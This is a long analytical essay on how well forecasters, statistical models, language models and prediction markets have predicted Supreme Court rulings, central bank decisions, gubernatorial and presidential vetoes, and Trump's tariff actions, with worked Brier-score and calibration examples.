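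*Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) compared methods of forecasting the Court's decisions in the term that began in October 2002. One method was a statistical model that used six facts about each case, such as its subject, the types of parties and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. The researchers fitted decision trees to the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together. If the lower court's ruling was liberal, for example, the tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor predicted a vote to reverse. It therefore predicted that she would vote to reverse in two cases about affirmative action at a university, which was right for undergraduate admissions and wrong for the law school.

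The other side consisted of 83 legal experts, 38 of them former clerks at the Court. They predicted only cases in their own fields and could consult anything they liked. Both sides had to make their predictions before the lawyers argued the case.

The model correctly predicted 75% of 68 cases. The experts' individual predictions were right 59.1% of the time, which is worse than always guessing "reverse" would do in an average term. The experts were slightly better at predicting the votes of individual justices, at 67.9% to the model's 66.7%. Their main weakness was predicting O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case. When the experts' predictions are combined by taking the majority view on each case, they got 40 right and 21 wrong, with 7 ties, and their gap with the model is no longer statistically significant.

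Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, tried to predict two centuries of decisions with a random forest, which averages many decision trees that each use a random part of the data. For each term from 1816 on, they trained the model only on earlier terms. It was right in 70.2% of about 28,000 cases, compared with 67.5% for a rule that predicts the most common outcome of the previous ten terms. The rule benefited somewhat from hindsight, because the researchers chose ten terms after seeing that this length worked nearly best. The model's gain of less than three points is still modest given how much data it had.

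The same three researchers then studied human forecasters. In *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (2017), they analyzed more than 600,000 predictions by some 7,000 players of FantasySCOTUS, a free online league Blackman had founded for predicting the justices' votes. A simple majority of the players was right in 66.4% of cases, barely better than the 64.6% from always predicting a reversal.

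The crowd's predictions were far more accurate when they relied mainly on players with good records. The researchers tested 277,201 ways of choosing and weighting players, and the best was right in 80.8% of cases. It uses the 22 most accurate players who have predicted at least five cases, and gives the top player about eight times as much weight as the last. Each method relied only on information available before the decision, but nobody could have known in advance which method would do best. The average method was right about 74% of the time, which is a fairer estimate of what a crowd can do. Players also had an advantage over the experts of 2002 because they could change their predictions until the night before a ruling.

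Language models have recently done a little better. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained an open model, Llama 3.1, on court filings and argument transcripts from the 2010 to 2023 terms and tested it on the 2024 term. It predicted 82% of the cases correctly, compared with 76% for FantasySCOTUS players and 73% for a rule of always predicting reversal. The Court decided fewer than 60 cases that term, so the model beat the players by only three or four cases and the rule by about five. The players were better at predicting individual votes. Stiglitz also used leading commercial language models to extract the key features from the filings, and if any of those models had been trained on news of the rulings, the features they extracted could have reflected some of the outcomes.

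| Forecast | Period | Cases right | "Always reverse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal experts | 2002 term | 59% | 63% (35-term average) |
| Statistical model | 2002 term | 75% | 63% (35-term average) |
| Random forest | 1816–2015 | 70% | 40% |
| Majority of league players | 2011–2016 terms | 66% | 65% |
| Average crowd method | 2011–2016 terms | 74% | 65% |
| Best crowd method, chosen afterward | 2011–2016 terms | 81% | 65% |
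| Random forest, rerun by Stiglitz | 2024 term | 73–75% | 73% |
| League players | 2024 term | 76% | 73% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 2024 term | 82% | 73% |

General-purpose chatbots look less impressive. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four models from the previous year, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on every argued case of the 2025 term. They concluded that the usual accuracy figures overstated the models' ability, because many correct predictions reflected only which justices usually vote together. The models also predicted too many ideological splits.

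Researchers disagree about whether the Court is getting easier to predict. In 2016, Katz and his coauthors thought it had become less predictable under Chief Justice John Roberts, because their model had performed worse relative to the simple rules. In 2026, Blackman wrote on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that newer appointments had left fewer votes in doubt. Both could be right, since the earlier data end before those justices arrived.

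### The tariff ruling

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that President Trump could not use an emergency-powers law to impose tariffs. The lower court had also ruled against him, so forecasters were right to ignore the "always reverse" rule, which would have pointed to a win for the government.

Polymarket traders put the chance of a government defeat at about 60% on the morning of the oral argument in November, and at about 75% once it was over. By early February they had it in the mid-70s. *One Question, Two Tariffs*, by Adler of Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, reports that the company's superforecasters were at around 80%. Those two forecasts correspond to Brier scores of about 0.06 and 0.04, a difference too small to mean anything in a single case. The change during the argument was larger, since a 60% forecast that morning would have scored 0.16.

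Adler is more interested in how Good Judgment and Polymarket worded their questions. The case concerned "reciprocal" tariffs on many countries and other tariffs that Trump had justified by citing drug trafficking. Good Judgment asked about each kind separately, and its forecasters at first thought the reciprocal tariffs were more likely to be struck down. Polymarket offered one contract on "Trump's tariffs." If the justices had upheld one kind and struck down the other, traders could have predicted the ruling exactly and still not known whether they would be paid.

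### Interest rates

Central bank decisions make it easier to compare forecasters, because each meeting ends with rates going up, going down or staying the same. In *Testing Polymarket's “Most Accurate” Claim*, Karvetski compared superforecasters with Polymarket traders on 25 meetings of the American, European, British and Japanese central banks. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.102 and Polymarket's was 0.126 (lower is better). The superforecasters also had the better score on 76% of the 1,756 daily forecasts.

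Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which has an interest in the result. He included every meeting and day for which both groups had forecasts, so he doesn't seem to have picked favorable cases. But 25 meetings is a small sample, and the 1,756 daily forecasts add less than they appear to, because someone who is right about a meeting on Monday will usually be right about it on Tuesday. He also gives no score for a simple rule such as "no change," which would show how hard the decisions were to predict.

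The gap is smaller than it sounds. If the scores add up the squared errors for all three outcomes, a forecaster who puts 77% on the correct outcome and 23% on one alternative scores about 0.102, while a 75/25 split scores about 0.125. Both groups were therefore fairly accurate, and Polymarket's traders scored far better than the 0.67 they would have got by giving all three outcomes equal odds.

Futures prices offer another benchmark. The value of these contracts depends on future interest rates, and analysts convert their prices into probabilities. Suppose the rate is 4% and the contract implies an average of 3.9% after the next meeting. If the only likely change is a cut of a quarter of a point, the price implies a 40% chance of that cut. The conversion is imperfect because some investors buy futures as insurance and will pay more than they think the contract is worth.

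Good Judgment reported in December 2025 that its superforecasters had beaten futures markets at forecasting interest rates for the third straight year. The best outside support comes from Joel Suss of the *Financial Times*, who looked at the data since January 2025 and wrote that the superforecasters "continue to beat the market," as Karvetski notes. The result also fits the American intelligence tournament's finding that small groups of superforecasters beat larger crowds. Still, the evidence for their lead comes mostly from Good Judgment, which sells the forecasts.

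### What makes some bodies easier to predict

The three bodies differ in too many ways for their scores alone to show which difference matters. The Supreme Court studies are more helpful because researchers have sometimes added or removed one source of information at a time.

Repeated decisions mainly help people find out which forecasters to trust. Katz and his coauthors were right in 65.7% of cases when they followed whichever league player had the best record so far, however short, and in 72.8% when they required a record of at least five cases. The Court can decide five cases within weeks, but five papal elections would take about half a century, and the electorate would have changed completely by then. Old results also become less useful at the Court, which affirmed most cases for much of its history and now reverses most of them.

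Published votes let a forecaster study each justice separately, which is impossible with cardinals. The value of published reasons is less clear. The experts of 2002 relied heavily on past opinions and lost to a model that did not use legal arguments, but they did better than the model on narrow questions of court procedure. In one such case, all three experts correctly predicted a unanimous ruling to affirm, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal.

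Ideology can be a good guide even in major disputes. Stiglitz's model was right about 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court tends to release its most contentious rulings. But Stillwell and Harrington found that in the following term, chatbots wrongly expected ideological splits in politically charged cases that the justices settled on technical grounds. A careful reading of the law probably helps most in cases like those.

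Hints about how the members are leaning also make their votes easier to predict. When Stiglitz trained a version of his model without the oral arguments, its accuracy fell noticeably. The justices' questions helped a lot in predicting the votes of Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor, but hardly at all for Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett.

Such hints can mislead. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) contrasts two cases from the 2025 term. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, the conservative justices sounded ready to weaken the Voting Rights Act, and they did. In *Chatrie v. United States*, reporters came away expecting the Court to let police keep collecting phone-location records in bulk, but the justices ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's records was a search under the Constitution.

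A justice may ask a hostile question just to test an argument. Central bankers, by contrast, usually talk about interest rates to prepare investors for what is coming. They face the same investors again at the next meeting, so a banker who misleads them will find it harder to influence them later. Trump had no such reason to be careful when he praised one candidate for Fed chair after another, since he would make that choice only once.

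## How predictable are vetoes?

A president picks a Fed chair once every few years, but a governor signs or vetoes hundreds of bills a year. Micheli reports in *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?* that California's legislature sent Governor Gavin Newsom 6,641 bills from 2019 to 2025. He vetoed 931 of them, or 14%.

| Year | Bills | Vetoes | Veto rate | Brier score for always saying 14% |
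|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,042 | 172 | 16.5% | 0.14 |
| 2020 | 428 | 56 | 13.1% | 0.11 |
| 2021 | 836 | 66 | 7.9% | 0.08 |
| 2022 | 1,166 | 169 | 14.5% | 0.12 |
| 2023 | 1,046 | 156 | 14.9% | 0.13 |
| 2024 | 1,206 | 189 | 15.7% | 0.13 |
| 2025 | 917 | 123 | 13.4% | 0.12 |
| All | 6,641 | 931 | 14.0% | 0.12 |

The 14% forecast scored best in 2021, even though it was further from the actual veto rate that year than in any other. Newsom vetoed so few bills that any low forecast did well. Forecasting 0% for every bill would have scored 0.14 over the seven years, so knowing the base rate is only a little better than assuming that Newsom signs everything.

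Nobody knew the 14% rate in advance, but a forecaster could have predicted Newsom's vetoes just as well from the record of the previous governor, Jerry Brown, who vetoed just under 14% of bills in eight years. Brown's predecessor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, a Republican facing a Democratic legislature, vetoed 26.5%. Applying Schwarzenegger's rate to Newsom would have been barely more accurate than never expecting a veto.

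### Contested bills

Many of the bills in these totals are uncontroversial, such as one in 2025 that requires schools to provide materials on preventing drowning. The average is therefore a poor guide to a bill with organized opponents, such as SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Nobody seems to have counted California's contested bills separately, so a forecaster has to rely on partial evidence.

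The timing of a bill is one clue to whether it will be vetoed. Lawmakers leave many of their hardest fights to the last days of the session. In 2024, Newsom vetoed about 18% of the bills passed in those days, compared with nearly 16% of all bills, according to the nonprofit news site CalMatters. The difference is small, probably because hundreds of routine bills also pass then.

The party of a bill's author is even less useful for predicting a veto. Percentages in Capitol Weekly's *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions* imply that in 2024 and 2025 Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed about 16% of bills by Democrats and 14% of bills by Republicans. Republicans' bills can't pass without Democratic votes, so the most partisan ones never reach him. He vetoed only about one in 180 bills written by committees, however.

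State senator Anna Caballero, who told CalMatters that she does "tough bills," had seven bills vetoed and ten signed in 2025. That is a veto rate of 41%, but reporters singled her out because she had more vetoes than any other lawmaker. Assemblymember Ash Kalra had 12 bills signed and none vetoed. A starting estimate of a 20 to 40% chance of a veto for a bill with strong opponents would fit these records, but it is little more than a guess.

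Newsom's stated reasons for past vetoes help somewhat in predicting whether he will veto a particular bill. In his 123 veto messages of 2025, he used the word "duplicative" 16 times, and in 28 messages he objected to a bill's cost and blamed the federal government's "hostile economic policies." According to LAist, he also blocks some bills because they are controversial or because powerful interests oppose them. A costly bill that the budget doesn't cover is presumably more likely to be vetoed, but we can't estimate how much more likely without knowing how many such bills he signed.

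Newsom also vetoed six bills in 2025 that he had vetoed before, and called two of them "nearly identical" to the earlier versions. But when Kalra narrowed a rejected bill on foreign labor contractors to cover only farmworkers, Newsom signed it.

A governor's habits can also change. In 2026, his last year in office, Newsom received 1,160 bills while preparing for a likely presidential run, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto* (2026). He angered unions and advocacy groups by vetoing bills on pensions, working from home and the environment (Walters, *Gavin Newsom paddles to the political right with 3 notable vetoes*, 2026).

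Researchers have better data on presidents, because they have sorted federal bills by importance. Cameron reports in *The Presidential Veto*, a review of the research, that presidents vetoed about 2% of all bills Congress passed from 1945 to 1992. They vetoed as many as 20% of the very important bills passed when the president's opponents controlled Congress. A forecaster who starts from the overall average can therefore underestimate the chance of a veto by a factor of ten for the bills that people most want forecasts for.

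### What a public threat adds

Presidents often object to a bill while Congress is still debating it. Since the 1980s they have usually done so in a Statement of Administration Policy, a document from the White House budget office. In some statements, the president threatens to veto the bill. In others, the administration writes only that his advisers would recommend a veto, which leaves him free to reject their advice.

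The Congressional Research Service compared the two kinds of threat in *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* (2020). Its analysts read all 963 statements that the two administrations issued on bills other than appropriations bills, which fund the government. They then looked up what happened to each threatened bill.

| Who threatened | Threats | Bill never reached the president | Signed | Vetoed | Vetoed, of those that reached him |
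|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president | 67 | 50 | 5 | 12 | 70.6% |
| Advisers | 280 | 244 | 33 | 3 | 8.3% |

The wording therefore matters a great deal. Of the 53 threats where the bill reached the president, 15 (28%) ended in a veto. A forecaster who said 28% every time would have scored 0.20, while one who said 71% after a president's own threat and 8% after an advisers' threat would have scored 0.12. That improvement is somewhat overstated because the rates were calculated from the same cases used to score them.

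The 70.6% is based on only 17 threats. Even if they were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 90%. They aren't independent, because the analysts counted each statement separately and some bills drew two. The 12 threats that ended in a veto concerned only eight bills, and the five that ended in a signature concerned between two and five. Counting by bill would therefore give a rate between 62% and 80%.

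A president who signs a bill after threatening to veto it hasn't necessarily backed down. The analysts recorded whether he signed, but not whether Congress had first removed what he objected to. They also left out threats made only in speeches or interviews.

A forecaster who waits for a written threat will miss many vetoes. Bush and Obama vetoed 12 bills each, and about half of those 24 vetoes came without a written threat. Obama had threatened six of his in writing, and Bush six or seven (the study gives both figures). Bush had also opposed three more of the bills he vetoed in writing, but without threatening a veto.

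### Why most threatened bills never arrive

In 294 of the 347 cases (85%), Congress never sent the bill to the president. The odds of a veto therefore depend heavily on how far the bill has advanced. While Congress was still debating, a threat in the president's own name led to a veto 18% of the time, and a threat from advisers about 1% of the time.

Some of these bills would have died anyway, and the analysts didn't track whether lawmakers moved the contents of others into different bills. But threats also change bills. In *Veto Rhetoric*, Kernell describes the written threats as counter-offers because each proposes language that would allow the president to sign. In 2009, for example, the Obama administration supported a defense bill in the House but warned that advisers would recommend a veto if one provision stayed in.

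Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, studied how Congress responded to veto threats. They examined all 162 first-time vetoes of bills above a minimum level of importance from 1945 to 1992, and a random sample of 281 bills that presidents signed. They searched presidential papers, congressional almanacs and newspapers for threats, including spoken ones, and judged whether Congress had given way.

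| What happened before the decision | Vetoed | Signed | Estimated veto rate among all such bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, no visible concession | 33 | 0 | 100% |
| Threat, some concessions | 36 | 27 | 17% |
| Threat, Congress gave in completely | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| No threat | 93 | 244 | 5% |

The sample includes every veto but only some of the signatures, and the last column corrects for this. Without the correction, a bill with partial concessions would seem to have a 57% chance of a veto instead of 17%. For all threatened bills, the corrected rate is about 21%.

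This suggests that forecasters can update a forecast after a threat simply by comparing the final text with the president's objections. The rates of 100% and 0% are too neat to take literally, though. Each signed bill of ordinary importance in the sample represents about 17 in the full set, so if a president had signed just one such bill after Congress ignored his threat, the 100% would have fallen to about two-thirds. The researchers also relied partly on presidents' signing and veto messages to identify concessions. Presidents have a reason to advertise what they won when they sign a bill, and to say that Congress offered nothing when they veto one.

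Here too, most vetoes (93 of the 162, or 57%) came without warning. Only about 5% of bills that nobody has threatened to veto are vetoed, but there are so many of these bills that they account for most of the vetoes.

### Why vetoes happen at all

If Congress knew exactly what a president would accept, it could send him the bill it liked best among those he would sign. Political scientists call this a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which the president compares with what happens if no bill passes.

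Suppose a program has no funding, Congress wants to spend $100 billion on it, and the president would ideally spend $20 billion. If he dislikes overspending as much as underspending, he will accept anything up to $40 billion, because $40 billion is as far from his ideal as zero. A Congress that knew this would send him a $40 billion bill, and he would sign it.

Now suppose congressional leaders know only that his limit is either $40 billion or $60 billion. The smaller bill is safe. The larger one gets them $60 billion if his limit is high and nothing if it is low. If p is the chance that it is high, and leaders value every billion equally, they do better on average with the larger bill when

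60p > 40

which means when p is more than two-thirds. Leaders who think p is 75% will therefore send the larger bill, knowing that he will veto it one time in four.

Cameron writes that vetoes occur when Congress "somewhat miscalculates what the President will accept," or when both sides gamble on whether Congress can override him with a two-thirds vote. The leaders in the example are well calibrated, but each veto still surprises them a little. Outside forecasters usually know less about the president than those leaders do. They also rarely get to forecast an obvious veto, because Congress has little reason to send the president a bill it knows he will reject.

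The exception is a bill that Congress sends because it wants a veto. Before an election, the president's opponents may pass a popular bill to make him reject it in front of voters. Cameron calls these "blame game" vetoes, and the usual example is George H. W. Bush's veto of the Family and Medical Leave Act. They should be among the easiest vetoes to forecast. Typical signs are a high-profile bill, an approaching presidential election, a Congress controlled by the other party, and a party-line vote too narrow to override a veto.

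Threats are harder to read, because a president may threaten a bill he would sign, hoping for a better one. Cameron and his coauthors tested a theory that presidents always carry out public threats unless Congress meets their terms. The theory failed badly, since they estimate that in 53% of threatened bills Congress made only some concessions and the president signed anyway. In a rival theory that fits better, a threat is just talk, but Congress still learns something from it, because a president who is happy with a bill has no reason to complain about it.

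The bargaining account fits California less well. Newsom's own party controls the legislature, yet he vetoes a far larger share of bills than presidents do. One likely reason is that a veto does a California lawmaker little harm, since she can reintroduce the bill the next year. The legislature also screens bills for him. CalMatters reported that Caballero chairs a committee that kills hundreds of bills a year in secret, often at the request of the governor's administration. She probably knew better than most people what he would accept, yet he vetoed more of her bills than anyone else's.

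### Trump's second-term vetoes

Ballotpedia's page *Donald Trump* lists two vetoes in his second term as of January 2026, both dated December 29, 2025. One bill would have eased repayment terms for communities that a Colorado water pipeline is meant to serve. The other would have added part of Everglades National Park to the land reserved for the Miccosukee Tribe in Florida. Republicans sponsored both bills, and both passed without a recorded vote against them.

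Trump gave no written warning. The White House's *Statements of Administration Policy* include nothing on either bill until January 7, 2026, nine days after the vetoes. He may have objected in private, but the vetoes surprised many lawmakers, according to NOTUS's *Dozens Of House Republicans Break With Trump*. Representative Jeff Hurd, a Colorado Republican who had co-sponsored the pipeline bill, said he was "deeply disappointed," Price and Kinnard reported in *Trump issues the first vetoes of his term*.

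Crerar (2025), in *Trump issues first veto of second term, blocks Colorado water pipeline*, notes that before the veto Trump had publicly promised to retaliate against Colorado over the imprisonment of Tina Peters, a former county clerk convicted in a case about election equipment. In his veto message he objected to the pipeline's cost, whereas in the Florida case he openly complained that the tribe had obstructed his immigration policies. A forecaster who read only the bills would have seen little risk of a veto, but considering whom Trump was angry with might have led them to give the Colorado bill a higher chance of one. Still, Trump could have punished the state in many other ways, so the promise alone didn't indicate that he would veto this bill.

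Both bills had passed unanimously, but in January the House failed to override either veto. Only 35 Republicans voted to override on the Colorado bill and about two dozen on the Florida one, although no Republican had forced a recorded vote on either bill when it first passed.

A month later, many House Republicans who privately opposed Trump's tariffs on Canada voted against a resolution to end them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs*. The resolution passed the House, but far too few Republicans supported it to override the expected veto. One member told the news site Semafor that he was "no fan of tariffs" but that the vote seemed more of "a political thing."

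## How often does a president do what forecasters expect?

A president can announce a tariff, fire an official or sign an executive order on any day he likes. Carolyn Silverman and Timothy O'Brien of Bloomberg Opinion checked how well traders foresee such actions, in a column that the Taipei Times reprinted. They collected 310 Polymarket contracts on things Donald Trump might do, all of which settled between his inauguration in January 2025 and September 30. Traders gave the actions an average chance of 34% on the day each contract opened, and Trump did 28% of them within the time allowed.

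Opening prices implied about 105 actions, and Trump took about 87. If the contracts were independent, luck alone would produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time. But one tariff announcement could settle several contracts at once, so luck is a more plausible explanation than that figure suggests.

Betting "no" on every contract would have returned 12%, while betting "yes" on every contract would have lost 20%. Someone who started betting "no" in June would have made 19%, so traders don't seem to have learned much from the spring's contracts. Silverman and O'Brien also sorted the contracts into five subjects and found that opening prices were too high in all of them. Betting "no" returned the most on tariffs and trade and on domestic policy.

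### How six points become 12%

A "no" contract costs whatever is left of the dollar, so when "yes" costs 34 cents, "no" costs 66. Suppose every contract had opened at exactly the average price. The "no" bettor pays 66 cents and collects a dollar 72% of the time, while the "yes" bettor pays 34 cents and collects a dollar 28% of the time:

"No": 0.72 / 0.66 − 1 = +9%

"Yes": 0.28 / 0.34 − 1 = −18%

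Each bettor gains or loses six cents per contract, but six cents is a larger share of 34 cents than of 66. The actual returns, 12% and −20%, differ from these shares partly because the published averages are rounded and partly because the contracts opened at many different prices.

American stocks gained about as much over the same period, which makes the 12% return less impressive. Betting "no" also ties up a bettor's money until the deadline passes, which may be one reason traders did not correct the error.

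The error also has little effect on accuracy. If 28% of events happen, a forecaster who says 28% every time gets a Brier score of 0.202 (lower is better), and one who says 34% every time gets 0.205. Accuracy depends much more on whether traders gave higher prices to the 87 things Trump did than to the 223 he didn't do, and the column doesn't report that.

### What the count leaves out

Silverman and O'Brien left out contracts that depended on Congress or an agency head, and contracts on whether Trump would say a certain word, attend an event, visit a place or meet someone. They also left out contracts on lowering or removing tariffs, so if Trump imposed a tariff and soon lifted it, imposing it counts as an action but lifting it isn't counted.

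Silverman and O'Brien analyzed 93 contracts separately because these were due to settle within two weeks of opening. Betting "yes" on all of them lost 3%, and betting "no" lost 13%. They attribute these results to prediction markets being more accurate over short periods. But if the prices had been accurate, both bets would have roughly broken even, apart from trading costs and luck.

The column also describes a comparison group of 372 contracts on politics and geopolitics unrelated to Trump but gives no results for it, so it can't show whether traders overestimate the chance of action by Trump in particular or of political action in general. His rate of 28% is at least not unusual. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) reports that 26% of all yes-or-no contracts settled on Polymarket by September 2026 ended in "yes", and Le found a rate of 31% for political contracts.

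The 28% figure doesn't measure how often Trump keeps his promises, because traders bet on many things he had never promised, and a promise he kept a week after the deadline counts as a "no". Silverman and O'Brien's advice to bet that he won't do most of what he says therefore goes further than their evidence.

### A formula for correcting prices

Le's finding that political prices sit too close to 50% comes with a general way to correct them, the formula

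logit(P) = a + b logit(p)

where p is the market price, P is the corrected probability, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). The number a shifts every forecast toward "yes" or "no". The number b is the recalibration slope. If a is zero and b is above 1, the formula pushes prices away from 50%. Le chose a and b to fit the outcomes of past trades.

| Time until the contract closes | Slope for politics, Kalshi | Slope for politics, Polymarket |
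|---|---|---|
| 12 to 24 hours | 1.48 | 1.39 |
| 1 to 2 days | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| 2 days to a week | 1.83 | 2.08 |
| A week to a month | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| More than a month | 1.73 | 1.08 |

A political contract on Kalshi that costs 70 cents a week before it closes has odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33 to 1. When a is zero, the formula amounts to raising the odds to the power b. Raising 2.33 to the power 1.83 gives odds of about 4.7 to 1, or a probability of about 83%. By the same calculation, a 30-cent contract has about a 17% chance.

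At first sight, this fits the Trump count well. Polymarket's average slope for politics is 1.45, excluding the last three hours, for which Le considers the data unreliable. With that slope, a price of 34% implies a probability of 28%, which is how often Trump acted.

The match is partly a coincidence, because the contracts didn't all open at 34 cents. The correction raises any price above 50 cents, so if half had opened at 14 cents and half at 54, it would have lowered the average only to 31%. The whole gap can therefore come from prices being too close to 50% only if most contracts opened near the average.

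Traders may instead have overestimated, at every price, the chance that Trump would act. In the formula, b would then be 1 and a about −0.28, which also turns 34% into 28%. But for a 70-cent contract on a Trump action, this version gives 64%, while Le's slope of 1.83 gives 83%. The column doesn't sort its contracts by price, so we can't tell which version is closer to the truth.

Le's results by type of contract are a reason not to apply the 83% to a president's decisions, because prices were furthest from the truth in some of the election contracts. Depending on the time left, the slopes ranged from 1.53 to 2.87 for Electoral College contracts but only from 0.54 to 1.64 for Trump administration contracts, so traders were too confident about the administration at some horizons. In both studies, the true chance for a cheap contract is probably lower than its price. For an expensive contract,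 it is safer to use the price without adjusting it.

Le's finding could also explain why both bets lost money on the 93 short-term contracts. Suppose half the contracts cost 20 cents and pay out 10% of the time, while the other half cost 80 cents and pay out 90% of the time. Betting the same sum on "yes" in every contract loses 19% on average, and so does always betting "no". Either way, the bettor loses 50% on the unlikely outcomes, which cost twice what they are worth, and gains only 12.5% on the likely ones.

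### Whether and when

Most contracts on a president's actions have a deadline, so their prices combine the chance that he acts at all with the chance that he acts in time. Fan and colleagues separated the two by comparing contracts on the same action with different deadlines. Suppose a contract on new sanctions by the end of the month costs 15 cents and one for the end of the year costs 60. These prices imply a 60% chance of sanctions this year and, if sanctions do come this year, a 25% chance (15 / 60) that they come this month.

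They applied this method to 338 groups of Polymarket contracts on geopolitical conflicts. Only about an eighth of the information in the prices was about when an event would happen. Traders predicted whether it would happen better than one could from the base rate, but they predicted the date hardly better than someone who assumed the event was equally likely on every remaining day.

The researchers also examined 208 unscheduled events that happened, many of them decisions by other governments. A day ahead, the main contract cost at least 50 cents for 56% of the events that traders could already bet on. It cost at least that much for all 51 scheduled central bank decisions. Among the unscheduled events, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, 76 cents for sanctions and diplomatic measures, and 32 cents for both ceasefires and military strikes. Leaders usually have to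 arrange meetings in advance, and traders can notice the preparations.

Fan and colleagues started from events that happened, so their 56% figure isn't an accuracy rate. Silverman and O'Brien started from contracts that opened, which explains why prices look too high in their study and too low in Fan and colleagues'. The comparison with central banks is more useful because it shows how much a fixed date and a public hint can help.

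### Tariffs before April 2, 2025

Traders were broadly right that Trump would raise tariffs. Two weeks after his election, Polymarket opened a contract on whether he would impose "large tariffs" in his first six months. The contract would pay out if the average American tariff reached 5% in either of the first two quarters of 2025 (Li and Xie 2026, *Trade Policy Surprises and U.S. Convenience Yields*). The average was 8.16% in the second quarter.

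Traders were worse at predicting specific tariffs. Policy Interns' *Betting on Trade* examined nine of the most easily traded tariff contracts of 2025, eight of which were yes-or-no questions. The Brier scores below use each contract's average price over its life.

| Contract | Average price | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% tariff on China in Trump's first 100 days | 13% | Yes | 0.76 |
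| Higher tariffs on Mexico before May | 16% | Yes | 0.71 |
| Trade deal with China before June | 37% | Yes | 0.40 |
| Large tariffs in the first six months | 61% | Yes | 0.15 |
| Tariffs on the European Union in the first 100 days | 71% | Yes | 0.08 |
| Tariffs on Mexico removed before May | 33% | No | 0.11 |
| Tariffs on Canada removed before May | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Tariffs on China removed before May | 7% | No | 0.005 |

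The average score is 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. The average price was 34%, the same as in Silverman and O'Brien's count, but five of the eight events happened. All four contracts on new or higher tariffs paid out, at an average price of 40%. Eight contracts are too few to contradict a count of 310, but they suggest that traders underestimated how likely Trump was to impose or raise tariffs in early 2025. Since "no" bets on tariffs did well over the full first nine months, traders probably overestimated that likelihood later.

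The largest error concerned China. On March 3, Trump raised the new tariff on Chinese goods to 20%, but traders put the chance of a 40% tariff below 10%. On April 2, which he called "Liberation Day", he raised it to 54%.

Economists also expected smaller tariffs than Trump announced. In March, Goldman Sachs expected the average American tariff to rise by 10 percentage points during 2025, twice its previous forecast. Three days before the announcement, its economists expected Trump to impose "reciprocal" tariffs averaging 15%, which would add 9 points to the overall average after exemptions, according to investingLive (2025). After the announcement, they estimated that all the tariffs announced that year would add 18.8 points and bring the average to about 21%, according to Goldman Sachs Asset Management.

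Nomura's *Liberation Day Tariff Policy Triggers Economic Forecast Revisions* (2025) also reports that the tariffs were more severe than the bank had expected. Other analysts agreed, according to *Analysts unanimously denounce Trump's liberation day tariffs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Sosnick's *Liberation Conflagration* (2025), written the day after the announcement as stocks were dropping sharply, noted that investors in stock options had seemed more worried about missing a rally than about a fall.

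These forecasters had a public date, unlike people predicting most tariff decisions. Li and Xie found that the timing of the year's announcements, many of which Trump made on social media, largely surprised traders. They measured the surprise by how far Polymarket prices moved in the half hour around each announcement.

### Threat and retreat

The higher reciprocal tariffs took effect at 12:01 a.m. on April 9, and Trump suspended most of them that afternoon for 90 days. On one small Polymarket contract, bets that he would back down paid out only if he announced a pause, delay or removal by midnight, a minute before the tariffs began (Struct, 2025). Traders who made those bets lost their money, even though he backed down less than a day after the deadline.

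American tariff policy then changed more than 50 times, according to the Tax Foundation, a Washington research group. The group calculates that exemptions and deals had lowered the average applied tariff from a peak of 21.5% to 13.6% by the end of 2025, before the Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs. The year-end rate was about 11 points higher than at the start of the year, close to the 10-point rise Goldman had forecast in March. That forecast had looked far too low on April 2.

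The forecast looks worse by another measure. The Tax Foundation also reports that tariff revenue rose from 2.4% of the value of imported goods in 2024 to 7.7% in 2025. But the 2025 figure covers the whole year, including the months before most of the tariffs began. A forecaster therefore needs to state both the date and the measure in advance, because otherwise almost any estimate can look right at some point.

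The best count of Trump's tariff threats is by Nicole Gorton-Caratelli and Chris Kennedy of Bloomberg Economics, who reviewed 49 threats and new trade investigations from his election in November 2024 to late January 2026 (reported in Treasury & Risk, 2026). Trump had followed through on about a quarter and had withdrawn or not yet imposed another 43%. The rest presumably included partial tariffs and unfinished investigations. He tended to retreat from the threats that drew the most attention, such as those that would have sharply raised the average tariff or endangered the trade truce with China.

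One in four is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that Trump will carry out a new tariff threat, and a lower estimate makes sense for a very large threat. The count is an imperfect base rate because Trump may still carry out some of the recent threats, which would raise the share. It also combines threats with investigations, which are a formal step toward a tariff and may well lead to one more often.

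Trump may drop a tariff threat because the other country has offered him something, just as a president may threaten a veto to get a better bill. A withdrawn threat therefore isn't necessarily a bluff. To predict whether he will impose a tariff, a forecaster also has to predict how the other government will respond.

Trump's advisers predicted those negotiations poorly. After the April pause, White House trade adviser Peter Navarro predicted "90 deals in 90 days," but there were two when the 90 days ended, according to PBS News' *Trump's tariff blitz produces few trade deals but lots of uncertainty* (2025). Navarro may have meant to encourage other governments to negotiate rather than to give his honest estimate.

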